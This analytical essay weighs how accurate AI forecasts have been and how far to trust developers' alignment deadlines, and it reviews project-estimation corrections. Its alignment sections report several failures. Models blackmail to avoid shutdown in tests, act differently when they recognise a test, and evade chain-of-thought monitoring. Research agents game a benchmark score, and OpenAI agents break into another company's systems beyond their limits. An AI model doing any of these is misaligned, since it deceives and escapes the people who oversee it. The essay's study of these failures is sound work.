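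The largest error was in revenue. Respondents expected about half the actual amount, although they were probably more bullish about AI than almost any other group. This was partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. The correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19 billion. Respondents also expected the public to worry about AI far more than it did.

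Progress was even faster on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart. Benchmarks are usually meant to stay useful for longer than 14 months, although they are not forecasts.

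Bold year-ahead predictions more often fail by expecting events too soon. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most of the misses got the direction right but came too early. In 2023, for instance, it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but that took longer. Its editors choose events that would surprise people, so a fairly low hit rate is to be expected. Still, the early misses suggest that forecasters are not always too cautious about AI, even if the most quoted recent errors were too cautious.

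### Three longer forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four others, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's team graded the first part of the scenario and judged that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. By November the scenario looked too slow, and Mowshowitz puts METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario.

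In the scenario, AI triples the speed at which a leading company finds better methods in January 2027. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of overall progress implies finding methods two to three times faster, so Anthropic may have reached this point about three months early. This compares one uncertain estimate with a single detail of the scenario. At the first grading, nine months earlier, progress had appeared to be behind the scenario. By this comparison, anyone who responded to that grading by moving their forecasts later would have moved them in the wrong direction.

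Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. Two years later, an independent grader using Claude's help judged three of the essay's eight main predictions on track, one wrong, and four open or too early to grade. The predictions about computing power and model ability had held up, and investment had exceeded what the essay predicted. The prediction judged wrong was that openly available models would fade. Chinese companies were still releasing such models, only three to six months behind the best. Revenue was also below the essay's sketch of about $100 billion a year, although it had far exceeded the survey's forecast for 2025. The forecast about AI researchers was still open, and METR's finding makes it look more likely to come true than it did in mid-2026.

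Ajeya Cotra finished third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that AI had about an 80 per cent chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20 per cent chance of doing each of five harder ones. Cotra graded these predictions on 13 August with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

| Area | Given 80% | Given 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at a new strategy game: not done |
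| Organising | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film from one paragraph: close | A ten-minute film fit for a festival: not done |
| Designing games | A simple story game: probably done | Ten hours of excellent text adventure: not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | A paper for a top journal: disputed |

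Cotra concluded that the milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted, but this may judge the forecast too harshly. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect AI systems to complete four tasks from the first column and one from the second by December. In August, with more than four months left, they had completed about three from the first and perhaps one from the second. Mathematics was far ahead of schedule, as results in the autumn confirmed, but the rest was close to schedule.

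Cotra's forecast for software was more clearly too low. METR rates models by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The record in January was just under five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By early March Cotra already thought this too conservative. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, passed 16 hours. METR's measurements stop being reliable at that point, so nobody may ever be able to score the forecast exactly.

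### Whether clear targets arrive sooner

One explanation for this mixed record is that AI developers reach a target on time or early when the work is mostly execution, because more computing power and existing methods are enough. A company orders its chips well in advance, so it knows roughly how much computing power it will have. If a program can mark the answers, the company can also train a model on an enormous number of attempts. Programs can't mark loosely specified work in this way, so progress on it should lag.

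In Cotra's table, AI could solve the hardest Olympiad problem in July but could not organise a wedding. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their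 first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings.

The models also rated their own output above better work by people, which may be the most important result. A model can't mark its own practice attempts if it can't recognise better work, so extra computing power helps it much less than it does in mathematics.

Epoch's test is limited evidence for the explanation. Models did worse at this work than their benchmark scores suggest, but nobody had forecast when they would pass, so the test can't show that they are late. The pass mark was also demanding. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, and an average of 82 per cent is close to useful.

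Revenue is a more serious problem for the explanation, because customers pay for help with messy, half-specified work, and in 2025 they paid nearly twice what the forecasters expected. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive at the rate optimists predict but useful at the slower rate sceptics predict, and concedes that revenue may be a counterexample. People may be paying mainly for help with well-specified work, such as code that a test can check, but the revenue figures don't separate this from half-specified work.

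Simon's chess forecast doesn't fit this pattern either. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and programmers in 1957 already knew the basic method of searching ahead through possible moves. Beating a champion still took four times as long as Simon predicted, because computers fast enough to do it were decades away. The survey's median forecast was too high only for SWE-Bench Verified, the benchmark that companies worked hardest to improve on.

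The proofs of 2026 are a bigger exception. Solving the Unique Games Conjecture was a research step because nobody had a method for it, yet AI solved it sooner than specialists expected. As with the well-forecast benchmarks, a computer could easily check the answer. Ease of checking may therefore matter more than whether anyone knows a method. If so, some research steps would be quicker than some ordinary jobs.

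Even that version is hard to test, because people mostly score forecasts about things they can measure. Vague targets either go unscored or are defined by the company trying to meet them, as with OpenAI's "intern" target. Cotra acknowledged choosing milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The evidence for the apparent lag in loosely specified work consists of a handful of tests and very few dated forecasts.

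The lag may not last, because models that are good only at well-specified tasks can still write the code and run the experiments for research into their own weaknesses. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic's redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

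## Developers' timetables for solving alignment

AI developers have also set dates for solving alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Developers can already test for some failures, such as lying or cheating on a task. But no alignment method is known to work on systems far more capable than people, so any date for aligning such systems depends on an unsolved research step.

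### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023 OpenAI formed its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, but it called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success.

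At the time, companies trained models to behave well largely by having people rate their answers, which stops working once people can't tell whether an answer is good. The team therefore planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at this research as a human. OpenAI could then run many copies and have them work out how to align more capable systems. To check whether it could trust such a researcher, the team would search automatically for dangerous behaviour and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

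Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, asked where the team needed to be along the way, and Leike worked back from the deadline.

| Date | Where the team wanted to be | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Knows which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy | OpenAI had disbanded the team in May 2024 |
| Mid-2026 | Automated alignment researcher mostly finished | OpenAI now aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
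| Mid-2027 | Core problems solved | Not yet due |

Leike expected the work after mid-2025 to be overwhelmingly engineering, so the plan allowed about two years for the research. In the constant-rate model, an 80 per cent chance of finishing within two years requires a hazard rate of about 80 per cent a year, which is very high for what Leike called a wide-open problem. He nevertheless told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". One reason he gave was that judging research is easier than doing it.

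The four-year deadline was only partly an estimate of how long the work would take. Leike told Filan that the team wanted a deadline that felt achievable and would still be useful if AI advanced very fast. The need to keep up with AI progress has no bearing on how long the research takes. He added that the project might take longer if models were too weak to help with the research, though the problem would then also be less urgent.

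Anthropic uses public goals in a similar way. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes them as a "forcing function" to make departments work together, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy institute GovAI, reports that they are meant to be "ambitious but achievable". Setting goals like these can be good management, but a company that uses them to push its staff should expect to miss some. Outsiders shouldn't read their deadlines as the dates the company thinks most likely.

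### The end of the Superalignment team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then disbanded the team of about 25 people, less than eleven months after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a report for Fortune, cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20 per cent. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips, and one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

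The promise was also too vague to check. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or one or two per cent at first and most of the total in the final year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have provided very little for three years without breaking the promise.

The project failed for organisational reasons before the research could be properly tested. The team published some work, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But its closure is very weak evidence about whether four years would have been enough. Similarly, we can't judge the American fusion plan of 1976 by its dates, because nobody funded it.

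Someone relying on an alignment date has to consider both the risk that the company stops supporting its team and the risk that a supported team fails to find a solution in time. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the company supports the team for the full four years, and a 50 per cent chance that a supported team succeeds in that time, the chance that the team solves alignment by the deadline is only 30 per cent.

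The original deadline, July 2027, is still seven months away. Somebody else could solve the problem by then, and the proofs of 2026 are a reason not to rule that out, but OpenAI's current schedule makes it look unlikely. The 2023 plan allowed three years for a system similar to the automated researcher that OpenAI now aims to have by March 2028. That date is four years and eight months after the start, about 1.6 times as long as planned. It is also eight months after the automated researcher was supposed to have solved the whole problem. The two systems may not be the same, so this comparison is rough.

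When OpenAI announced its research intern in September 2026, it acknowledged that it did not yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes AI systems more capable.

### Interpretability by 2027

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) gave dates for a narrower problem, interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal workings. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei himself would "bet strongly" on a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, which he compared to an MRI scan, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The MRI is probably a more demanding target, so the two dates don't contradict each other. But quoting 2027 as the year Amodei expects to understand AI models confuses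 a company goal with his forecast.

In 2025 Anthropic was still far from fully understanding how its models work. It had found more than 30 million features, meaning patterns of internal activity that match recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic would have found about 3 per cent or less. Researchers had also traced a few circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a piece of reasoning. One circuit led from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits.

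Developers may not need a complete map of a model's internals, however. In one Anthropic exercise, a team gave a model a hidden flaw, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes in the January essay *Alignment is not solved* using internal measurements to estimate how much better models behaved because they recognised a test, which is a practical diagnosis of one suspected problem. In September, Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, still thought that researchers could find small mechanisms inside a model but that "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand" (*An Alien Mind*, 2026). Pachocki was not assessing Anthropic's tools, but the remark suggests that reliable detection of most problems is still some way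 off.

Progress can also reverse, because a safety method that works on this year's model may fail on the next one. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at manipulating what they do write. The probability models of a research step omit the risk of such reversals, since they assume that a solved problem stays solved.

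### No agreed test for "solved"

Nobody will be able to judge clearly whether the interpretability goal has been met. "By 2027" could mean by the start of that year, which is less than four weeks away, or by the end of it. To know whether a tool detects most of a model's problems, researchers would need a full list of those problems, including the ones that no tool has found. They can plant flaws and count how many an auditor catches, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

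The Superalignment goal was even less precise. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. OpenAI did not say who belonged to that community or how many of its members had to agree.

Capability targets are much easier to score than alignment targets. Even people who had expected GPT-6 Astra to fail the hardest part of FrontierMath could see that it had passed. Alignment tests produce scores too, but a good score may not mean that the model is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute point out that developers cannot put a very capable system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They conclude that developers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments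 on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals about the real system.

A company could announce on the due date that it had solved alignment, and its critics could deny it from the same test results. "Solved" has the same defect as "technically feasible", a phrase Marshall and Meckling criticised because nobody could refute it. A developer could make a narrower promise, for example that outside auditors would find at least 45 of 50 hidden flaws within a month. Everyone would then know whether the developer had kept the promise, although keeping it would not prove that a superintelligent system was safe.

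Leike told Filan that he worried less about a system everyone considered unsafe, because nobody would release it. He was more afraid of a system that was probably aligned, with a few experts still worried and the company losing perhaps a billion dollars for every week it waited. Under that pressure, a vague definition of success makes it easier for the company to declare the problem solved.

### Whether steady engineering will be enough

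Some researchers expect to solve alignment by the same trial and error that improves other software. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike is more optimistic than ever. Anthropic measures misbehaviour by having one AI system tempt a model to misbehave while another judges the result. In models from September 2025 onwards, fairly simple changes to the training data cut one serious kind of misbehaviour, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, to almost nothing on these tests.

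Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an early 2026 survey of researchers' opinions, includes others who have become more confident. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can learn from repeated failures because each new model is only a modest step beyond the last. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress.

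The two camps agree on quite a lot. Leike accepts that aligning superintelligence is an unsolved problem and that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can understand what today's models do. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, describes most current models as pretty well aligned. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that methods for supervising capable models had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start to break once models were far beyond human ability. The camps disagree mainly about whether success with today's models will carry over to such models.

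Pachocki doubts anyone can know yet when alignment will be solved. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, and he doesn't expect one soon without the help of more powerful AI. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored other limits they should have respected. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But he thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, and he wants developers to slow down until they agree on safety standards.

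According to Transformer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, fears that developers will run out of time for trial and error before AI reaches human level. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if each generation of AI helps to judge whether the next is safe, an undetected mistake at one stage can undermine every later judgement. If there are five such handovers, and each has a 95 per cent chance of being sound when all the earlier ones were, the chance that all five are sound is only about 77 per cent.

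Garriga-Alonso's argument is strong when failures are visible and survivable, as most have been so far. It is much weaker when a mistake looks like success, because developers can't learn from it until they notice it.

### Whether AI can do the alignment research

OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on AI to do most of the research, and Anthropic has now tested this approach on a small scale. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable answers (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). This problem resembles that of people supervising a superintelligence.

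The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, if the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right and the strong model would get 80 per cent after training on correct answers, a method that reaches 70 per cent scores 0.5. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

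When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method poorly. The agents also found ways to cheat. In a set of math problems, the most common answer was often correct, and the agents used this to score well without solving the supervision problem.

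In a second study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods for ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. The methods reduced each failure in small models, and the best ones also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven.

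The comparison favoured the agents because they could try again for up to two days, while the human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so the selection effect that Smith and Winkler described probably inflated its measured score. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper version of the study, nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Pachocki warns that such training can teach a model to compromise its good intentions to reach a difficult goal.

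Even so, these studies show that AI can now do useful alignment research when a program can score the result. For a failure with a good benchmark, automation may remove the research step almost entirely. For the rest of alignment, it mostly replaces one research step with another. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing measurements that agents can improve on without gaming them. Nobody has a reliable way to design such a measurement for a system that people can't understand.

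Leike answers that people don't have to solve that problem themselves. He says they only need a trustworthy automated researcher as good as they are, and that they will still be able to read its work. In *Alignment is not solved* he concedes that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising difficult tasks without clear answers. But he thinks agents could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments. He adds that decisions requiring research judgement take up very little of his team's time. Even so, a step that takes little time can determine whether the rest of the work succeeds, much as one new process step could stop a whole chemical plant.

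Bowkis and colleagues doubt that reading the agents' work will be enough. Training an AI system on human approval removes the mistakes people notice but leaves the ones they miss. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so repeating an experiment may not catch an error.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is secretly misaligned, and it passes ten tests, each of which would catch a misaligned model half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is misaligned falls to 0.02 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten tests depend on the same false assumption and would miss any misaligned model. The chance of misalignment is then 2.5 per cent, about a hundred times higher. Running a hundred tests of the same kind would reduce it only to 2.4 per cent. Agents can produce more tests with little effort, but someone still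 has to find out whether the shared assumption is true.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents' judgement on the records of real projects that finished after the agents' training data ends. Researchers could show agents each record up to a point partway through the project, then compare the agents' decisions with people's. Good results would support Leike's expectation that AI can take over the research. But the test would cover only questions that people had already answered, and nobody has yet worked out how to align a superintelligence.

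## How to adjust a developer's estimate

Several governments now require officials to correct builders' estimates for railways, spacecraft and weapons before using them. Researchers have tested two of these corrections, reference class forecasting and NASA's 70 per cent rule, by comparing projects that used them with projects that didn't. The evidence is weaker for the British Treasury's uplifts, independent cost estimates and developing new technology separately. Nearly all these methods assume that the builder will eventually finish, so an outsider who applies them to an AI developer's date also has to account for the chance that a research step fails.

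### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for applying the outside view. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) breaks it into three steps. The forecaster chooses a set of similar past projects, works out how far each one missed its estimate, and decides where the new project belongs in that range.

Suppose a new road has a budget of £100 million before any allowance for risk. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) covers 977 road projects. Half of them overran by 16 per cent or less, and four in five by 47 per cent or less. A budget of £116 million should have about an even chance of being enough, and £147 million an 80 per cent chance. An IT project with the same initial budget would need no increase for an even chance, but would need £150 million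 for an 80 per cent chance.

Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park found that 39 transport projects approved after that date overran by 5 per cent on average, compared with 38 per cent in an earlier review of 50 large public projects. This comparison overstates the method's benefit. The older estimates seem to date from an outline business case, while Park measured from construction approval, when engineers had finished the design and much of the usual growth had already happened. Park also left out cancelled projects.

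A comparison with 68 American transport projects is fairer, because Park measured both countries' projects over the same years and from a similar stage. The American planners used computer simulations but no reference class. Their budgets were supposed to be enough for 70 per cent of projects but were enough for only 53 per cent. The British budgets were enough for 24 of 39 projects, or 62 per cent, against a target of 50 per cent. That small surplus could easily be luck, because if the true chance were 50 per cent, at least 24 of 39 projects would stay within budget about one time in ten.

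The method corrected the bias but left a wide spread, as Marshall and Meckling expected of any standard correction. Individual British projects remained unpredictable, with results ranging from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over. Their standard deviation was 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American projects.

Other tests apply the method to finished projects. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, found that it beat the usual forecasting methods on both cost and time. The review for the Department for Transport concluded that it does so only when the past projects are similar, large and numerous enough, and suggested that 20 to 30 suffice. It also found that forecasts are most accurate when they combine the outside view with the builder's own detailed estimate. The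 consultancy that wrote the review holds Flyvbjerg's database and so has an interest in the method, but its advice to combine the two gives the builder more influence than a pure outside view would.

Experts disagree about whether the method works on people who underestimate deliberately. Park reports that Flyvbjerg expected little from it in such cases. Kahneman thought it would still work if an independent body did the check, because the forecast would then depend on past results, not the builder's motives. A builder who expects a correction can also start with a lower figure. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a case study of a budget made with this method, argues that trying to remove bias completely is futile. Park's results support Kahneman's view, at least for roads, which made up 35 of the 39 British projects.

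### The Treasury's standard uplifts

British officials who have no good records of their own can use a table of percentages. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* gives these ranges.

| Project type | Add to cost | Add to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 2–24% | 1–4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 3–44% | 1–20% |
| Non-standard buildings | 4–51% | 2–39% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 6–66% | 3–25% |
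| Equipment and development | 10–200% | 10–54% |

The higher figure in each range is the average past overrun at an early stage, so many projects did worse. Officials start there and reduce the uplift as the project team deals with the causes of overruns. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital estimated at £100 million starts with an uplift of 51 per cent. Hiring proven contractors, reusing a design that has worked elsewhere and surveying the site removes about a quarter of the uplift, which lowers the forecast from £151 million to £139 million. Officials can reduce the uplift only with clear evidence, which somebody independent should verify.

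The last row covers software and "leading edge projects", so it is the closest to AI. Adding 54 per cent to an 18-month plan gives about 28 months. This adjustment produces a single date without estimating the chance of failure, and it doesn't account for how many research steps the plan contains.

These percentages describe past overruns, and tests of how well they correct new estimates are scarce. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that rail costs grew by only 7 per cent on average after the uplifts and allowances then in use were applied, but rail projects can't show whether 200 per cent is right for leading-edge technology. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) tells departments to base uplifts on their own past errors, and to use the standard table only if they have no such evidence. Chemical companies can use the RAND formula,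 which is more tailored to their projects. Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (1983) explains how to apply it to a new plant.

### NASA's 70 per cent rule

Since 2009, NASA has required its large projects to estimate their chance of meeting both the budget and the launch date. If a project has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each target, and the two are independent, its chance of meeting both is 64 per cent.

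A NASA project team attaches costs to every task in its schedule and lists the risks, with the likelihood and effect of each. A computer then simulates the project thousands of times. NASA promises Congress a cost and date that 70 per cent of the simulated projects meet, but usually gives the project manager only enough money for a 50 per cent chance and holds the difference in reserve.

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) looked at the first ten projects to launch under the rule. Five went over budget, but only two by more than 10 per cent. In the decade before, 85 per cent of projects had overrun, and costs had grown by 53 per cent on average.

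Some of the improvement came from measuring against later estimates. The Mars Science Laboratory overran its revised budget by 3 per cent but cost 83 per cent more than NASA's 2006 figure. The auditors also found that several teams had chosen a confidence level to fit the estimate they already had. The simulations could not include risks that nobody had thought of. When the James Webb Space Telescope went through the process in 2011, its launch was planned for October 2018. It launched more than three years later than planned.

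*The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince, 2019) compares projects' own design-stage estimates with their final costs. Development costs grew by an average of 28.0 per cent under the policy and 27.5 per cent without it, so the policy did not improve the projects' own estimates. NASA's commitments, which included the reserve, were much closer to the final costs. On average, thirteen missions finished about 20 per cent above their own estimates, but between 3 per cent below and 5 per cent above NASA's commitments, depending on the data set.

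*The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth* (Lang, Hunt and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the policy had reduced growth as intended. The two studies may disagree because they start from different estimates. If so, the policy works mainly by adding money to estimates that are still too low, which is useful to Congress but doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the project.

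According to GAO's *NASA* (2025), 30 of 53 major projects kept their overruns below 15 per cent, but three large projects in the Artemis moon programme accounted for almost half of the total overrun.

### Independent estimates and separate development

American law requires an independent cost estimate before a major weapon goes into production. The estimators must not answer to the military department developing the weapon, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA* quotes a White House claim that the Pentagon's independent estimators had cut median cost growth from 27 to 3 per cent since 2009. The White House was defending that office against a proposal in Congress, and its claim had no comparison group. The median also doesn't show how large the worst overruns were. Independent estimators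 have no motive to bid low, but they can still be wrong, as were the observers who overestimated how long other students would take.

GAO advises developing immature technology separately, which takes the research step out of the schedule. Its evidence is a correlation, and Hans and colleagues found exceptions to it. RAND's *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* similarly recommends splitting large programmes that use cutting-edge technology into simpler parts where possible. In July 2026 the Pentagon agreed to put GAO's advice into its policy for fast-track programmes, but GAO notes that the Pentagon has not yet fully carried out many earlier recommendations it agreed to.

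An AI developer could follow this advice and announce a product only after a prototype works. Legislators can't always wait that long, because passing a law may take longer than turning the prototype into a product. While the research step is still unsolved, they need an estimate of how likely it is to succeed.

### "18 months, 80 per cent confident"

Suppose a developer says it is 80 per cent confident that within 18 months its AI system will carry out month-long machine learning research projects without human help. An outsider can start by listing what has to happen for this to come true.

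| Step | Kind | Chance of being ready in time |
|---|---|---|
| Open a new data centre, train a larger model by known methods, run routine tests | Execution | 0.8 for all of it |
| Train the model on research that no program can mark | Research | 0.6 |
| Get the model to notice its own wrong turns over weeks of work | Research | 0.5 |

All these inputs are illustrative and fairly generous, and nobody has measured them for a real company. About half of the 1,318 IT projects with schedule records in the Department for Transport review finished late, so 0.8 for execution is better than the record of those projects. A 60 per cent chance of solving a problem in 18 months implies a hazard rate of about 61 per cent a year, twice the rate in the wristband example.

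If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24 per cent. The chance is higher if the two research steps tend to succeed together. If the easier one always succeeds when the harder one does, both succeed half the time, and the total chance reaches its maximum of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent.

The list also shows where the outsider and the developer disagree. If the developer accepts 80 per cent for execution, its 80 per cent for the whole plan implies that the research is certain to succeed. The developer must think either that both research problems are practically solved or that execution is much safer than the outsider believes. Discussing those two possibilities would probably be more useful than arguing about whether 80 per cent is too high.

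### Combining the two forecasts

The developer knows things the outsider doesn't, so the outsider shouldn't just replace 80 per cent with 24. One way to combine the two estimates is to average their log-odds. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, or ln(p/(1 − p)).

| | Chance | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 80% | 4.00 | 1.39 |
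| Outsider | 24% | 0.32 | −1.15 |
| Equal weight | 53% | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| One quarter on the developer | 37% | 0.60 | −0.52 |

If the developer's forecast gets a quarter of the weight, the combined log-odds are 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.75 × (−1.15), or −0.52, which converts to 37 per cent. Averaging the percentages directly would give 38 per cent with these weights and 52 per cent with equal weights, so the method hardly matters here. It matters more when somebody claims to be almost certain, because log-odds give an extreme forecast more influence. An outsider who dislikes that can use the ordinary average.

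The next table starts from the 37 per cent forecast and changes one input at a time. The ranges are guesses too.

| Input | Low and high values | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the developer | 10% and 75% | 29–68% |
| Harder research step | 0.2 and 0.8 | 21–50% |
| Easier research step | 0.3 and 0.9 | 24–48% |
| Developer's stated confidence | 60% and 95% | 32–47% |
| Link between the research steps | Independent and together | 37–51% |
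| Execution | 0.5 and 0.95 | 28–42% |

The forecast depends most on the weight given to the developer's estimate, then on the harder research step. It depends much less on the developer's exact confidence. If the developer said 95 per cent instead of 80, the forecast would rise by only 10 points. The outsider should therefore spend little time on the data centre's schedule and a lot on finding out how much the developer knows about the two research problems.

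### How much weight the developer deserves

A working prototype is strong evidence, particularly if outsiders have used it. NASA's MAVEN mission to Mars finished 17 per cent under budget, and its managers credited mature technology, an early grasp of the risks and stable leadership rather than the 70 per cent rule. But a prototype should usually change the outside estimate first. If it shows that the harder research step is solved, that step's chance of success rises from 0.5 to 1 and the outside estimate doubles to 48 per cent. With the weights unchanged, the combined forecast then rises from 37 to 57 per cent. Also raising the developer's weight because of the prototype would count the same evidence twice.

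The developer's estimate should also get more weight if the developer has fixed a test in advance and somebody else will run it. When a developer judges its own success, its estimate of 80 per cent may be a good forecast of what it will announce but a poor forecast of what users will get, as in the case of OpenAI's research intern. If there is no test, neither the developer's probability nor the outsider's means much, so the outsider should choose a test before giving one.

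Private results are the best reason to listen to an insider, but they are also the hardest to use, because a developer always has unpublished experiments and is more likely to mention the promising ones. An outsider can give these results weight if an independent evaluator has seen the full set, including the failures, and can publish a conclusion. METR's work at Anthropic came fairly close to this, though the company redacted much of the evidence. A vague remark that internal results look exciting deserves almost no weight, because developers can say it at any time.

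An outsider can use a record of similar claims to correct the developer's figure before combining it with the outside estimate. If half of a company's earlier "80 per cent" claims came true, its next 80 per cent claim should count as about 50 per cent. Giving that corrected figure equal weight with the outside estimate gives a forecast of 36 per cent. The claims have to be of the same kind. The clinical trial investigators knew something about their results but almost nothing about their schedules, so their record on one would have been misleading about the other.

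A developer that is raising money has a reason to name an early date. This doesn't prove dishonesty, but it justifies giving the date less weight, especially if the date appears in a pitch to investors and not in any document that carries legal penalties for misleading them. The outsider should also consider how they came across the claim. If they noticed it because it was the earliest of ten companies' forecasts, it is likely to be too early even if all ten were honest, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

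### When insiders have been right

One possible objection is that, as of 2026, AI insiders' recent forecasts have been right or too cautious. Outside experts underestimated the autumn's proofs, the AI companies' revenue and the acceleration of AI research. Lengthening every insider forecast by 54 per cent would have given worse predictions than accepting them all unchanged.

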